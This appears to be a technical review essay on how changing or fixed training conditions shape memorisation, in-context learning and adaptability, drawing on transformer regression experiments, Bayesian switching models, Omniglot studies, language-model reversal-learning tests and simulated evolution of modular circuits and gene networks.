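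If that is right, the number of tasks matters mainly because a large random sample looks more like a normal distribution. Turnbull and Simon tested this with a simple network in three dimensions and only four training tasks, chosen to have mean zero and equal spread in every direction. The network handled new tasks almost perfectly and had not memorised the four after a billion samples. They also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks and adjusted the tasks' kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. The transformers began memorising later when the kurtosis was closer to that of a normal distribution, and they kept generalising to the end of training when it matched exactly.

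### Letting the tasks change

All of these experiments used a fixed set of tasks. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues kept the eight-layer transformer and the eight-dimensional problem but changed the set during training. They varied M from 2 to 4,096, trained each network for 524,000 steps, and ran every combination of settings with seven random seeds.

In one version the tasks drift. After every training step, each task makes a small random move:

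t ← (1 − γ/2)t + √γ ξ

Here ξ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, and γ sets how fast the tasks change. The factor (1 − γ/2) pulls each task slightly towards zero, which keeps it from drifting too far away. The program also occasionally rejects a move, so that each task, taken alone, has the same normal distribution at every step. At the slowest speed, γ = 0.00001, a task stays closely related to its old value for about 200,000 steps. At the fastest speed in the main results, γ = 0.01, the relation fades within a few hundred steps.

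The other version replaces tasks outright. Each of the M positions in the set holds R different tasks during training, where R is 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, and the replacements happen at random, separate times. At R = 1 the tasks never change, and at R = 1,000 a task lasts 524 steps on average.

With fixed tasks, the networks reproduced the known pattern of matching the specialised predictor when M was small and ridge regression when M was large. When tasks changed faster, this transition happened at a smaller M, whether the tasks drifted gradually or were replaced suddenly.

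Raventós and colleagues measured the number of tasks at which the effect of extra training changed. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues measured a slightly different transition, based on which predictor the finished network resembled. Their largest set, 4,096 tasks, was well below the earlier study's threshold, and they did not test whether changing the tasks during training moves that threshold too.

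Very fast change could also prevent learning. With two tasks drifting at γ = 0.01, none of the seeds converged, and the training loss swung between about 1 and 10. The loss was close to that of ridge regression, but the predictions were not, so these runs are not evidence of a general rule. Speeds of 0.1 and above also produced neither memorisation nor the general rule. The researchers replaced seven other runs that failed when the other seeds with the same settings did not. One of the seven had fixed tasks, so changing tasks cannot explain all of these failures.

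### Memorising a moving target

Below the transition, the networks kept updating what they had memorised, so their predictions followed the specialised predictor for the current tasks rather than for an early set. With 32 tasks, the predictions followed the specialised predictor when the tasks were fixed and when they drifted at γ = 0.0001, but moved towards ridge at γ = 0.001 and above. Some networks briefly approached ridge near the start of training before turning back, much as Carroll and colleagues had seen with fixed tasks.

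Very different assumptions about which tasks are possible may lead to the same average prediction, so predictions alone can mislead. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Effiezal Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) therefore introduces a way to recover those assumptions from a transformer's output. The method starts with an empty sequence and a random x. The transformer gives a probability distribution for y, and the program draws a value from it and adds the pair to the input for the next step. After 64 pairs, ordinary least squares finds the task vector that fits them best. Repeating this 5,000 times produces a sample of the tasks that the transformer treats as likely before it has any data.

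For this test, Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues trained a variant of their network that outputs a distribution instead of a single number. With 32 fixed or slowly drifting tasks, the recovered tasks stayed close to the current set. At γ = 0.001 and 0.01, the recovered tasks lay between the current set and the full normal distribution. At γ = 0.1, a speed at which the original networks had failed to settle, they closely matched the normal distribution.

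These tracking results come from one seed per setting, unlike the main comparison. One case fits neither solution well. With a single drifting slope in one dimension, the recovered slopes sometimes followed the true slope and sometimes stayed clustered near zero. The researchers take this as a sign that the network was near its threshold. But ridge assumes slopes spread widely around zero, so a network whose slopes cluster near zero has not simply switched to ridge.

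### What change might be doing

Bayesian updating accounts for much of what happens with fixed tasks, but in its simplest form it ignores the order of the data. Averaged over a long enough run, the drifting and the replaced tasks both follow the same normal distribution, so a learner that ignored order should end up with ridge however fast the tasks changed. Many networks instead followed the specialised predictor for hundreds of thousands of steps. The slowest runs may have been too short to average out, but a learner that ignored order would still have no reason to favour the current tasks over those from 100,000 steps earlier, as these networks clearly did. To cover this case, the Bayesian accounts of fixed training would need to include some form of forgetting.

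Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues reject the idea that change works only by increasing the total number of tasks, because it predicts a much larger shift than they found. A network with M = 32 and R = 1,000 trains on 32,000 different tasks, about as many as Raventós and colleagues needed for ridge. In many runs the total exceeded the threshold for fixed training, but many of those networks still memorised the current set.

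A changing set of M tasks pushed networks towards the general rule more than M fixed tasks did, but it seems to have pushed them less than a fixed mixture of all the tasks that ever appeared. These results give a developer who already has all the tasks no reason to present them in sequence instead of mixing them.

One of the two remaining explanations is that a network responds to the variety of tasks it has trained on recently. Suppose that only the last 5,000 steps count. With M = 32, those steps include about 35 different tasks when R = 10 and about 340 when R = 1,000. The network would then tend to memorise in the slow case and use ridge regression in the fast one, as it would when trained on fixed sets of those sizes. Turnbull and Simon studied only fixed sets, but their work suggests a variant of this explanation, in which tasks pooled over a recent stretch resemble a normal distribution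 more closely than the 32 present at any moment.

The recent-memory explanation can fit a wide range of results because the length of the memory is adjustable. One of the researchers behind the experiment also doubts the mechanism. In a comment on the forum post *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, they argue that if a memorised task shifts slightly, the network probably overwrites the old version with the new one. It would then store one task, whereas the recent-memory explanation counts several.

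The other explanation is that training favours solutions that need no relearning. Every batch reinforces the parts of the network that carry out ridge regression, because the same calculation works for old and new tasks. The parts that store particular tasks become outdated as the tasks change, so training has to keep correcting them.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the slope has drifted from 1 to 0.7 but the network still stores 1. After two pairs with inputs 1 and 2, the specialised estimate is off by 0.3, a squared error of 0.09. Ridge's expected squared error is about 0.05, however fast the slope has moved. A slope typically takes about 900 steps to drift by 0.3 at γ = 0.0001, which gives the network some time to relearn it, but only about nine steps at γ = 0.01.

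The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because faster change raised recent variety and also made stored tasks go out of date sooner.

The fixed pool of tasks that Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues propose could help distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the pool has 64 tasks, with eight in use at a time. However fast the set changes, recent memory can never hold more than 64 tasks, but a network that memorises only the current eight must keep relearning. If a network memorises all 64 when they are mixed together but learns ridge when they rotate, recent variety can't be the whole reason. If it memorises the whole pool even when the tasks rotate, the result would fit both explanations, because a network that has stored all 64 tasks doesn't need to relearn any.

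They also suggest estimating the length of recent memory at one speed of change and using it to predict the results at another. If the prediction fails, something other than recent variety must be involved. No published study appears to have run either test by early December 2026. The later papers on this regression problem, from July and November, used fixed tasks.

### How far the result might carry

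The networks in this experiment were tiny by current standards, each taking about 45 minutes to train on a single chip, and they were trained only on linear tasks with synthetic data. The design also gave the general rule a large advantage. Every task, from the start of training to the final test, came from the same normal distribution, so one rule was right for all of them and the network could learn it from any part of training. A language model's successive training stages may not share such a rule. The experiment also did not test tasks from outside that distribution.

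*Predictability Shapes Adaptation* found similar results on other problems, training transformers to continue sine curves and to classify handwritten characters. Stable conditions favoured storing the answers in the weights, while in-context learning was favoured when the input contained reliable cues, especially if conditions changed often.

Reinforcement learning gives more reason for caution. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents on a series of task distributions, updating their weights throughout. Agents with more diverse tasks lost less performance at any single switch, and at the highest diversity they started on the new tasks about as well as they had finished the old ones. Over nine switches, however, the agents with the most diverse tasks learned the least. Their performance kept improving on the first distribution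 but stayed flat on each new one, which suggests that training kept refining what the distributions had in common at the expense of what was particular to each.

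## How fixed weights can learn to adapt

In the regression experiments, the hidden task stayed the same within each sequence. Suppose instead that it can change partway through, and that a network trains on many such sequences, all drawn from one fixed distribution. To do well, the network must learn to detect a change and respond to it. Its behaviour will then vary with conditions during use, although its weights stay the same.

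### A source that may switch

Imagine a machine that tosses coins and has two hidden states. In one state 90% of its tosses are heads, and in the other 90% are tails. It starts in either state with equal probability, and before each toss it switches to the other state with probability 0.1. Let p be an observer's probability that the machine is in its heads-biased state. Before each toss, the observer allows for a switch:

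p ← 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

After the toss, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

after heads: p ← 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

after tails: p ← 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p))

A second observer believes that the state never changes, and so skips the first step. The table follows both through heads, heads, tails.

| | Assumes a fixed source | Allows for switching |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first toss | 50% | 50% |
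| After heads | 90% | 90% |
| Before the second toss | 90% | 82% |
| After heads, heads | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Before the third toss | 98.8% | 88.1% |
| After heads, heads, tails | 90% | 45% |

In the last step, the observer who allows for switching compares 0.881 × 0.1 = 0.088 with 0.119 × 0.9 = 0.107, and 0.088 is 45% of the total. This observer puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 47%, while the other observer puts it at 82%.

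The difference grows with longer runs. After twenty heads, the observer who assumes a fixed source needs twenty tails to return to 50%. The other drops below 50% after a single tail, however many heads came before it. Each observer's rules of calculation stay the same throughout, and only p changes.

### How training finds the rule

A network can learn such a rule just by predicting the next toss in many sequences. Let ξ(x) be the probability of a sequence x under the whole training distribution, and ρ(x) the probability that the network gives it. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the network's probability, then on average it exceeds the lowest possible loss by

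E[log ξ(x) − log ρ(x)]

This gap is never negative, and is zero only if the network's probabilities match those of the training distribution. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the best possible network therefore predicts like a Bayesian observer who knows how the machine works. A trained network may fall short of this because it cannot represent this way of predicting or because training fails to find it.

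The network also needs a memory. Without one, it could only give heads a 50% chance on every toss, because the machine is equally likely to be in either state if the earlier tosses are unknown. For the coin machine, the memory only needs to hold p. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), Ortega, Wang and colleagues describe trained memory in general as a store of the statistics that the Bayesian calculation needs. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and here slow changes to the weights produce a faster learning procedure that works without further weight changes.

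Genewein and colleagues tested whether ordinary training achieves this. They generated sequences of 256 zeros and ones in which the probability of a one changed abruptly at hidden points. They trained transformers, which can look back at every earlier symbol, and recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from step to step. For two of the switching patterns, they compared the networks with exact Bayesian algorithms. On one pattern, the best training runs of every type of network came close to the optimum, except for the simplest recurrent network, which did slightly worse. On the other, every network matched the optimal algorithm almost exactly in all ten runs.

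*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a transformer could do such a calculation for regression when the hidden task changes once. One layer keeps running totals of products of the inputs and outputs, which are enough to compute a ridge regression. To estimate the task since a suspected change at pair 12, the next layer subtracts the totals up to pair 12 from the current totals. The network does this for every possible change point and averages the resulting predictions, giving more weight to change points that fit the data better.

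This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. But in experiments with 30 pairs and a change somewhere between the 10th and the 20th, the trained transformers closely matched Bayesian averaging. The uncertain timing of the change still increased their error. Before the change, they were less accurate because their predictions had to allow for the possibility of one. Just after it, their error rose to almost ten times its usual level, and they needed several more pairs to recover.

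A model can adapt by using old data instead of discarding it. In one version, the new task was nearly the old one with its signs reversed. A transformer that had information about when the change would come learned to use pairs from the old task to predict the new one.

### Which data favour learning from context

A network must use its context to predict sequences that change without warning. With most data, it can also store answers in its weights. Much of the later work on which of these a network learns to do builds on *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). The paper used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence showed eight labelled drawings and then a ninth to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either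 memorise the label or copy it from a matching drawing in the sequence.

Two tests separated these strategies. In one, the sequence showed two new characters, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the network could find the answer only in the context. Guessing would be right half the time. In the other, the final drawing was of a familiar character that had not appeared earlier in the sequence, so the network had to remember its label from training. Guessing would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

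In-context learning became stronger when more of the training sequences were clustered, meaning that the final character appeared three times among the eight examples. It also became stronger when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, which made each one rarer. Both changes weakened memorisation. Giving each character several possible labels, with one used consistently within a sequence, also strengthened in-context learning. Greater variety among the drawings of a character had the same effect, because it hindered memorising more than matching.

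Ordinary text has similar properties. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) notes that documents tend to mention a concept several times or not at all, and that most words are rare.

When every character was equally common, the networks used one strategy at the expense of the other. They could use both when frequencies followed Zipf's law, where the frequency of the r-th most common character is proportional to 1/rˢ. With s = 1, roughly the value for natural languages, the networks memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from context, but they never memorised the rare ones. With larger values of s, a few characters dominated and in-context learning disappeared.

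*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) finds that training distributions with many extreme cases help a model pick the right task after a distribution shift but harm generalization, especially when data is scarce.

The type of network also matters. On Chan and colleagues' data, recurrent networks of the same size as the transformers never learned from context. The recurrent networks that Genewein and colleagues trained did learn from context. One difference is that their coin-like sequences had no fixed answers to memorise.

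### Why in-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked and then faded while memorisation slowly improved, even when every training sequence contained the information needed to answer from context. The training loss kept falling as in-context learning faded, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the change.

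More characters slowed the decline, and a Zipf exponent of 1 delayed it. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. The most reliable remedy was a moderate penalty on large weights, which stopped the decline for as long as the networks were trained, but they then memorised little or nothing. The researchers did not test full language models. They suggest that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of language may explain why nobody had reported such a decline in those models.

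In-context learning can give way to a strategy that combines memorised labels with information from the context. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) studied two-layer transformers that saw two labelled drawings of characters and then a third to label. By the end of training, the networks had memorised each character's label, but could use this knowledge only if the right label appeared somewhere in the sequence. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, networks followed the swapped labels early in training and the memorised ones later.

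Both strategies used the second layer to find a label and copy it to the output, and that layer hardly changed when the network switched strategy. The main change was in the first layer, where attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions) stopped attending to the previous item and began attending to the current one. In-context learning could not emerge quickly unless the slower strategy developed alongside it, so the two strategies helped each other develop before one displaced the other.

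Memorising can replace copying from context even when both strategies give the right answer, because copying requires the network to match two different drawings of a character. An imperfect match leaves a little loss that memorising can remove. In line with this, in-context learning persisted when the final drawing was identical to one in the context.

Wurgaft and colleagues turn this kind of competition into a formula. Like Carroll and colleagues, they weigh how well a solution fits against how complex it is, but they also predict the network's outputs in numbers. After N training steps, the log-odds of the memorising solution over the general one are

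a · Nᵇ · ΔL − C

ΔL is how much lower the memorising solution's average training loss is, and C is the penalty for its extra complexity. Each solution's complexity is estimated by compressing its code and data as far as possible. The constants a and b, and a third constant inside C, are fitted to the network's behaviour. The value of b is below 1 because extra training data brings diminishing returns. The network's prediction is an average of the two solutions' predictions, weighted by these odds.

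The odds are even when N = (C / (aΔL))^(1/b). If b is 0.5, halving the loss advantage delays this point by a factor of four, and a higher complexity penalty delays it further. Adding tasks both shrinks the loss advantage and raises the complexity penalty, which explains the faster-than-linear delay in the urn experiments. With only three constants fitted on part of the data, the formula accounted on average for 97% of the variation in the transformers' regression predictions, and it also did well under conditions not used in the fitting.

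The formula treats the two solutions as separate and competing, so it leaves out the mechanisms that Singh and colleagues found they share. Network size also has no single effect. Wurgaft and colleagues saw more memorising when they widened the layers that process each position separately, whereas in the 2023 experiments, fading was slower when the network's internal representation of each item was wider.

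In all the Omniglot fading experiments, the labels were fixed throughout training, so a memorised label stayed correct. If labels changed from one sequence to the next, memorising them would bring no lasting advantage, and the formula would predict no fading.

### Tuned to the changes seen in training

A learned procedure contains assumptions about how often conditions change, and when. For example, a network trained on coin machines that switch with probability 0.1 will overreact to every stray tail from a machine that switches with probability 0.01. After a long run of heads and then one tail, it gives the heads-biased state a probability of 47%, when the correct figure is 91%. A network trained on the machine that rarely switches reacts too slowly to one that switches often, because its estimate drops to about 50% only after a second tail.

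Genewein and colleagues observed this kind of specialisation. In one of their patterns, a sequence had an even chance of switching at its midpoint, each half had an even chance of switching at its own midpoint, and so on. They tested networks trained on this pattern with segments of random length, and those that had fitted the pattern best tended to perform worst. Performance also fell gradually on sequences longer than the 256 symbols used in training. When switches came at regular intervals, networks learned the timing and did as well as a predictor that was given each switch point, but that knowledge is useless once the timing changes.

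Dudley and colleagues gave one transformer the range in which the change would fall, between the 10th and 20th pairs, and withheld it from another. The second did about as well as the first because it had learned the range from its training sequences. Such training gives a network no basis for predicting a change at the 25th pair.

Developers can widen the range of changes a network can adapt to by including many rates and kinds of change in the fixed training distribution. The network then needs more evidence, because it must infer the rate of change as well as the current state.

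### Language models when conditions change

Nobody has catalogued the many kinds of change in a large language model's training text, so researchers have no exact optimum to compare the model with, but they can measure how quickly it discounts old evidence. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) gave small open models 100 observations, such as rolls of a loaded die, and changed the source after the 50th. The models behaved more like an observer who discounts old evidence at a steady rate than like one with perfect memory. At a rate of 10% per step, for example, a roll counts for about 35% of its original weight ten steps later. Models further trained to follow instructions discounted old evidence faster.

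Forgetting old evidence at a steady rate helps after a change but discards useful evidence while conditions are stable. Most of the models' error came from the difference between the best-fitting forgetful observer and the truth, so behaving consistently did not make the models accurate.

Models show a different weakness when they choose actions. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had models choose between two planets 250 times. One planet gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. Then both gave one 50% of the time, and then the original odds were reversed. Each set of odds lasted at most 16 trials. The models were told in the prompt that the better planet might change, but not when, and they had to answer with a single letter. The table gives averages for this fixed order of odds.

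| | Switched after a loss | Trials spent on the old best planet after a change | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| Humans (reference data) | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

Staying put after one loss can be sensible, since even the better planet fails one time in five, but staying for seven trials after the odds change uses up much of the time before the next change. A good win total can hide this slow adjustment. When the odds changed in random order, Gemini 3 Flash won 136 times, close to the human total, although it switched after only 21% of its losses.

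Wang and colleagues also report that random order made the models persist for longer. Their measure probably exaggerates this effect, because about a quarter of the cases in random order return to the same best planet after a period of equal odds, and the measure counts staying there as persistence.

Language models adapt faster when they can infer a new rule from one mistake. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), accuracy fell to nearly 0% for both models and people after an unannounced rule change. In sessions where they could infer the new rule from a single error, models recovered to about 80% on the next trial and people to over 90%. In other sessions, both relearned the answers gradually.

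Agents that use software tools may get less obvious evidence. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave language-model agents several groups of tools that could do the same job, then silently changed which group was reliable. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. Less capable models often didn't use the reliable group at all, while frontier models kept using it alongside the others.

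Telling a model about a change can improve its predictions without retraining. Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained forecasting model the dates of policy changes in Thai disease records. This reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts that spanned a policy change.

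## Simulated evolution under fixed and changing goals

A trained network can adapt to new conditions without changing its weights, whereas an evolving population adapts by changing its genomes. The goals a population evolved under earlier can affect how many genetic changes it needs to meet a new one. Researchers can simulate evolution many times from scratch, keeping the goal fixed in some runs and changing it in others.

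Simulated evolution usually uses a genetic algorithm. The program starts with a population of random genomes, such as strings of zeros and ones, and scores what each genome encodes on some task. This score is the genome's fitness. The program then copies genomes into the next generation, favouring the fitter ones. It swaps segments between some pairs, flips a few bits at random and repeats the cycle. Fitness depends only on the current goal, so being easy to adapt later does not raise a genome's fitness.

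### Circuits with a fixed or a switching goal

In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved simulated circuits of up to 12 NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Each circuit had four inputs (x, y, w and z) and one output, and a 104-bit genome described its wiring. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gave the right output. Each population had 5,000 circuits and evolved for 100,000 generations.

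Some populations had the same goal throughout:

G1 = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

XOR outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. For other populations, the goal switched every 20 generations between G1 and two variants. Each variant replaced one XOR with EQ, which outputs 1 if its inputs are the same:

G2 = (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z)

G3 = (x XOR y) OR (w EQ z)

Kashtan and Alon introduced this kind of change in 2005. They called such goals modularly varying because the overall goal changes while the same sub-goals recur in different combinations.

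G1 and G2 require different outputs whenever w and z are equal, which happens for eight of the 16 inputs, so a perfect circuit for G1 drops to 50% accuracy when the goal switches to G2. After a few thousand generations of switching, populations often recovered from a switch within a single generation, usually through one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved towards G1 alone needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to reach G2 or G3.

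The switching populations had met three goals and the others only one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of changing goals from the effect of having several. But a fixed mixture of the same goals would not have worked in this case. If fitness in every generation were the average score on all three goals, a circuit that always outputs 1 would score 75%, because it is right on 12 of the 16 inputs under each goal. A perfect circuit for G1 would average only 67%. No circuit could beat 75%, because for every input, 1 is the correct output under at least two of the three goals. The circuits receive no cue about the current goal, so mixing the goals would favour a circuit that ignores its inputs, and the circuits need some time under each goal instead.

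### Why one or two mutations were enough

Circuits that evolved under switching goals were modular. One group of gates handled x and y, another handled w and z, and a third combined their results with OR. A small rewiring turned an XOR group into an EQ group without changing the rest of the circuit. The OR group stayed useful under every goal, much as ridge regression stayed useful for the transformers whose tasks changed. Circuits that evolved under the fixed goal computed the same function but were not divided into these groups.

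Parter and colleagues also looked for genome positions that changed with the goal. They measured the mutual information between each position and the goal:

information = H(position) − H(position | goal)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains once the goal is known. If two goals are equally common, the result is one bit for a position that is always 0 under one goal and 1 under the other, and zero for a position that has the same value under both. In one evolved circuit, two of the 104 positions stood out, one linked to G2 and the other to G3. Parter and colleagues call such positions genetic triggers because one mutation there switches a module between two prepared forms. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (2026) describes a comparable switch in bacteria.

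In the modular circuits, a mutation in one module typically changed about 1% of the gate outputs in other modules, compared with 4% in the fixed-goal circuits. Almost any member of the switching populations could reach the other goals in a few steps. These populations were less genetically varied than the fixed-goal ones, so their speed did not come from having more kinds of circuits to draw on.

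The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated RNA molecules, whose sequences determine how they fold. The fixed goal was a clover-leaf shape with hairpins, which are stretches where the molecule folds back on itself. The switching goals replaced one hairpin with an open loop. Again, populations with switching goals adapted quickly, and a single mutation could open or close a hairpin. But mutations affected other modules about as much as they did in the fixed-goal molecules, and the overall benefit was smaller. Any molecule with the right shape already has separate hairpins, whereas a circuit can compute a modular function with wiring that isn't modular.

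### Goals that the population had never met

To test generalization, Parter and colleagues started new populations with equal numbers of genomes that had evolved under fixed goals and under switching goals, and gave them an unfamiliar goal. When the goal combined familiar sub-goals in a new way, as (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z) would for circuits, descendants of the switching-goal genomes took over in about 75% of circuit runs and 68% of RNA runs.

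Another test used 20 goals in which one sub-goal was new, such as an AND in place of an XOR. The circuits evolved under switching goals won about 70% of these contests, and their advantage was larger on harder goals. In the RNA simulations, switching gave no significant advantage when a sub-goal was new.

The switching circuits lost their advantage on randomly chosen goals. They adapted no faster than the fixed-goal circuits, and sometimes more slowly, and each type came out ahead in about half the comparisons. The goals on which the switching circuits had done better all combined x with y and w with z, and then combined the two results. A random function of four inputs generally can't be divided this way, so circuits built around that division had no advantage.

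When the goal alternated between two randomly chosen functions, populations typically found no solution from which they could quickly adapt to either one. For some pairs, the solutions happened to be a few mutations apart, and populations learned to switch between them, but they still adapted poorly to other goals. The benefit of changing goals therefore depended on what the past and future goals had in common. Without shared structure, change at most helped populations readapt to goals they had already faced.

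The adaptable circuits usually needed more gates than the best circuit for a single goal. When Parter and colleagues returned them to a fixed goal and penalised large circuits, the adaptability declined within a few tens of generations. They say even a slight penalty is enough to cause this, but the penalty in the reported runs was 0.2 for every gate beyond ten, which is substantial when a perfect circuit scores 1.

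### Evolution that overfits

*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) explains such successes and failures with ideas from machine learning, treating past environments as training examples and possible future environments as a test set. On this view, evolution overfits if development produces the forms that selection favoured in the past so reliably that useful new forms become hard to reach.

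Their simulated organisms had genes that regulated one another. These interactions turned an initial pattern of gene activity into an insect-like adult with four parts, each of which could take two useful states, such as wings present or absent. The researchers defined a class of eight adult forms and switched the goal among three of them. After 24 million generations, they froze the interactions, started development from random patterns of gene activity and recorded which adults appeared.

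| Generations between switches | Adults that development produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One form, which matched none of the goals |
| 40,000 | All three goals and, less often, three new combinations of their parts |
| 2 million | The first two goals |
| 4 million | The first goal only |

Under the fastest switching, the single form that evolved had each part in the state that most of the goals required, a compromise like the circuit that always outputs 1. Under very slow switching, the organisms adapted so closely to the early goals that they could not evolve to meet the later ones. Intermediate rates worked best, but no rate produced all eight forms. When the goals switched every 20,000 generations, the match to the three goals kept improving while the match to the full class improved at first and then worsened, as is typical of overfitting.

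Any three goals make every pair of parts look related, even though the parts vary independently over the whole class. If each part's two states are written as +1 and −1, independence means that the product of any two parts' states averages zero over the class. Over three goals, the average can only be ±1/3 or ±1. The gene network can pick up these accidental relations.

Machine learning's standard remedy is regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions. Kouvaris and colleagues added a cost for interactions between genes:

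fitness = match to the current goal − λ × cost

L2 regularisation penalises the average squared strength of the interactions, which mainly affects strong ones. L1 regularisation penalises their average absolute strength, which pushes every interaction towards zero equally hard and so eliminates weak ones. In this model, the accidental relations between parts produced mostly weak interactions, while the real relations within each part produced strong ones.

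With L1 regularisation and λ = 0.22, development produced all eight forms, although selection had favoured only three. With λ = 0.4, the penalty outweighed the benefit of matching the goals, and the organisms learned nothing. L2 regularisation kept overfitting from getting worse, much as early stopping would have. Random noise in the goals only delayed overfitting. Kouvaris and colleagues had predicted that L1 would do best on this problem because the parts were independent, so the ranking of these methods might differ where the parts depend on one another.

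### Modular structure without changing goals

Selecting for short connections can also produce modules when the goal never changes. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a target pattern. After 25,000 generations, median modularity was 0.42 in runs that selected for both accuracy and short connections, and 0.18 in runs that selected only for accuracy. The modularity score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network.

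Clune and colleagues then changed the goal from reporting whether both halves contained a target to reporting whether either did. Networks evolved with a connection cost adapted in a median of three generations, compared with 65 for those evolved without it. When the goal changed from "either" to "both", the medians were 12 and 222.5. The cost still applied after the change, so it may have sped up adaptation directly as well as preparing the networks for it. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that connection costs also lead modules to form a hierarchy, which improves adaptability beyond the effect of modularity.

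Clune and colleagues found the highest modularity when they combined changing goals with connection costs. The cost helped most when goals changed too slowly to produce many modules without it.

Another explanation for modularity is specialisation. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, evolved networks of ten genes to produce one pattern of gene activity. After 500 generations, they also selected for a second pattern, which each network had to produce from a different starting state. Five genes had the same activity in both patterns and five did not. Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations, because connections between the two groups of genes interfered with producing both patterns. Modularity did not rise when all ten genes differed between the patterns.

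This design is close to the fixed mixture that would have failed with the circuits. Selection favoured both patterns in every generation, and the starting state indicated which one was needed. Presenting goals together can therefore produce modules if the organism can tell the goals apart. The networks could also reuse their modules, since a new pattern that joined half of one old pattern to half of another evolved much faster than a random pattern.

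Changing goals don't always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) reports that alternating targets did not increase modularity at any parameter setting, even when only half of the relevant genes had to change. That model also represented genes differently from Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's, so the alternation may not explain the result. The form of mutation also matters. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) reports that mutations that add random numbers to interaction strengths rarely lead to modules. Modularity in an evolved system is therefore weak evidence that its goals changed.

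### Familiar changes and new ones

Later experiments distinguish readiness for familiar conditions from readiness for new ones. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) evolved self-replicating computer programs that competed for space. Two environments rewarded different logical tasks with extra processing time. At the end, the researchers generated all of the more than three million variants within one or two mutations of the most common program and counted how many were perfectly suited to the other environment.

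The median count was at most one after evolution in a constant environment. It was about 4,600 when environments alternated every 300 generations, and about 45,800 when they alternated every 30. When the rewarded tasks changed at random, it was 16.

These prepared variants did not help in an environment with 127 new tasks. When the researchers fixed the mutation rate, programs with different histories did about equally well. When the rate could evolve, it stayed much higher in environments that changed every 30 generations, whether regularly or randomly, than in constant ones. Programs from the regularly alternating environments then acquired about 42 of the new tasks, compared with 30 for their common ancestor. When the researchers gave the evolved mutation rates to programs from the fixed-rate runs, the same differences between histories appeared. This showed that the advantage in new conditions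 came from producing more variation of every kind.

Most of these studies used only a few related goals. Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025), in *The variability of evolvability*, tested 105 pairs of goals. They simulated gene networks that had to grow particular patterns in a strip of cells. Switching between two goals raised the highest fitness for some pairs and lowered it for others, compared with a fixed goal. In one case where switching lowered it, evolving towards the first goal left the population in a state where most mutations did not affect fitness under the second, so selection had few fitness differences to act on.

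The researchers examined 15 pairs more closely. In two, populations became better at producing improved offspring after a switch, as Parter's circuits had. In two others, evolution produced single genomes that grew the right pattern from either starting state, and some of these also succeeded from starting states that had not appeared during their evolution. Many of the remaining pairs showed no gain in adaptability.

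Petak and colleagues also kept the goal fixed and replaced the switches with bursts of random mutation. The bursts raised fitness in 13 of the 15 cases, more consistently than switching did. Part of the benefit of changing goals could therefore come from dislodging populations that are stuck. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pairs that gained most from switching were not the ones that gained most from random mutation.

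Switching generally raised average fitness and made genomes more robust to mutation. Parter and colleagues, however, had found that genomes evolved under a fixed goal tolerated mutations better. Petak and colleagues suggest that their switching populations settled on broad peaks, where most nearby genomes are also fit. Parter's switching populations settled at the boundary between solutions to different goals, where a single mutation can have a large effect.

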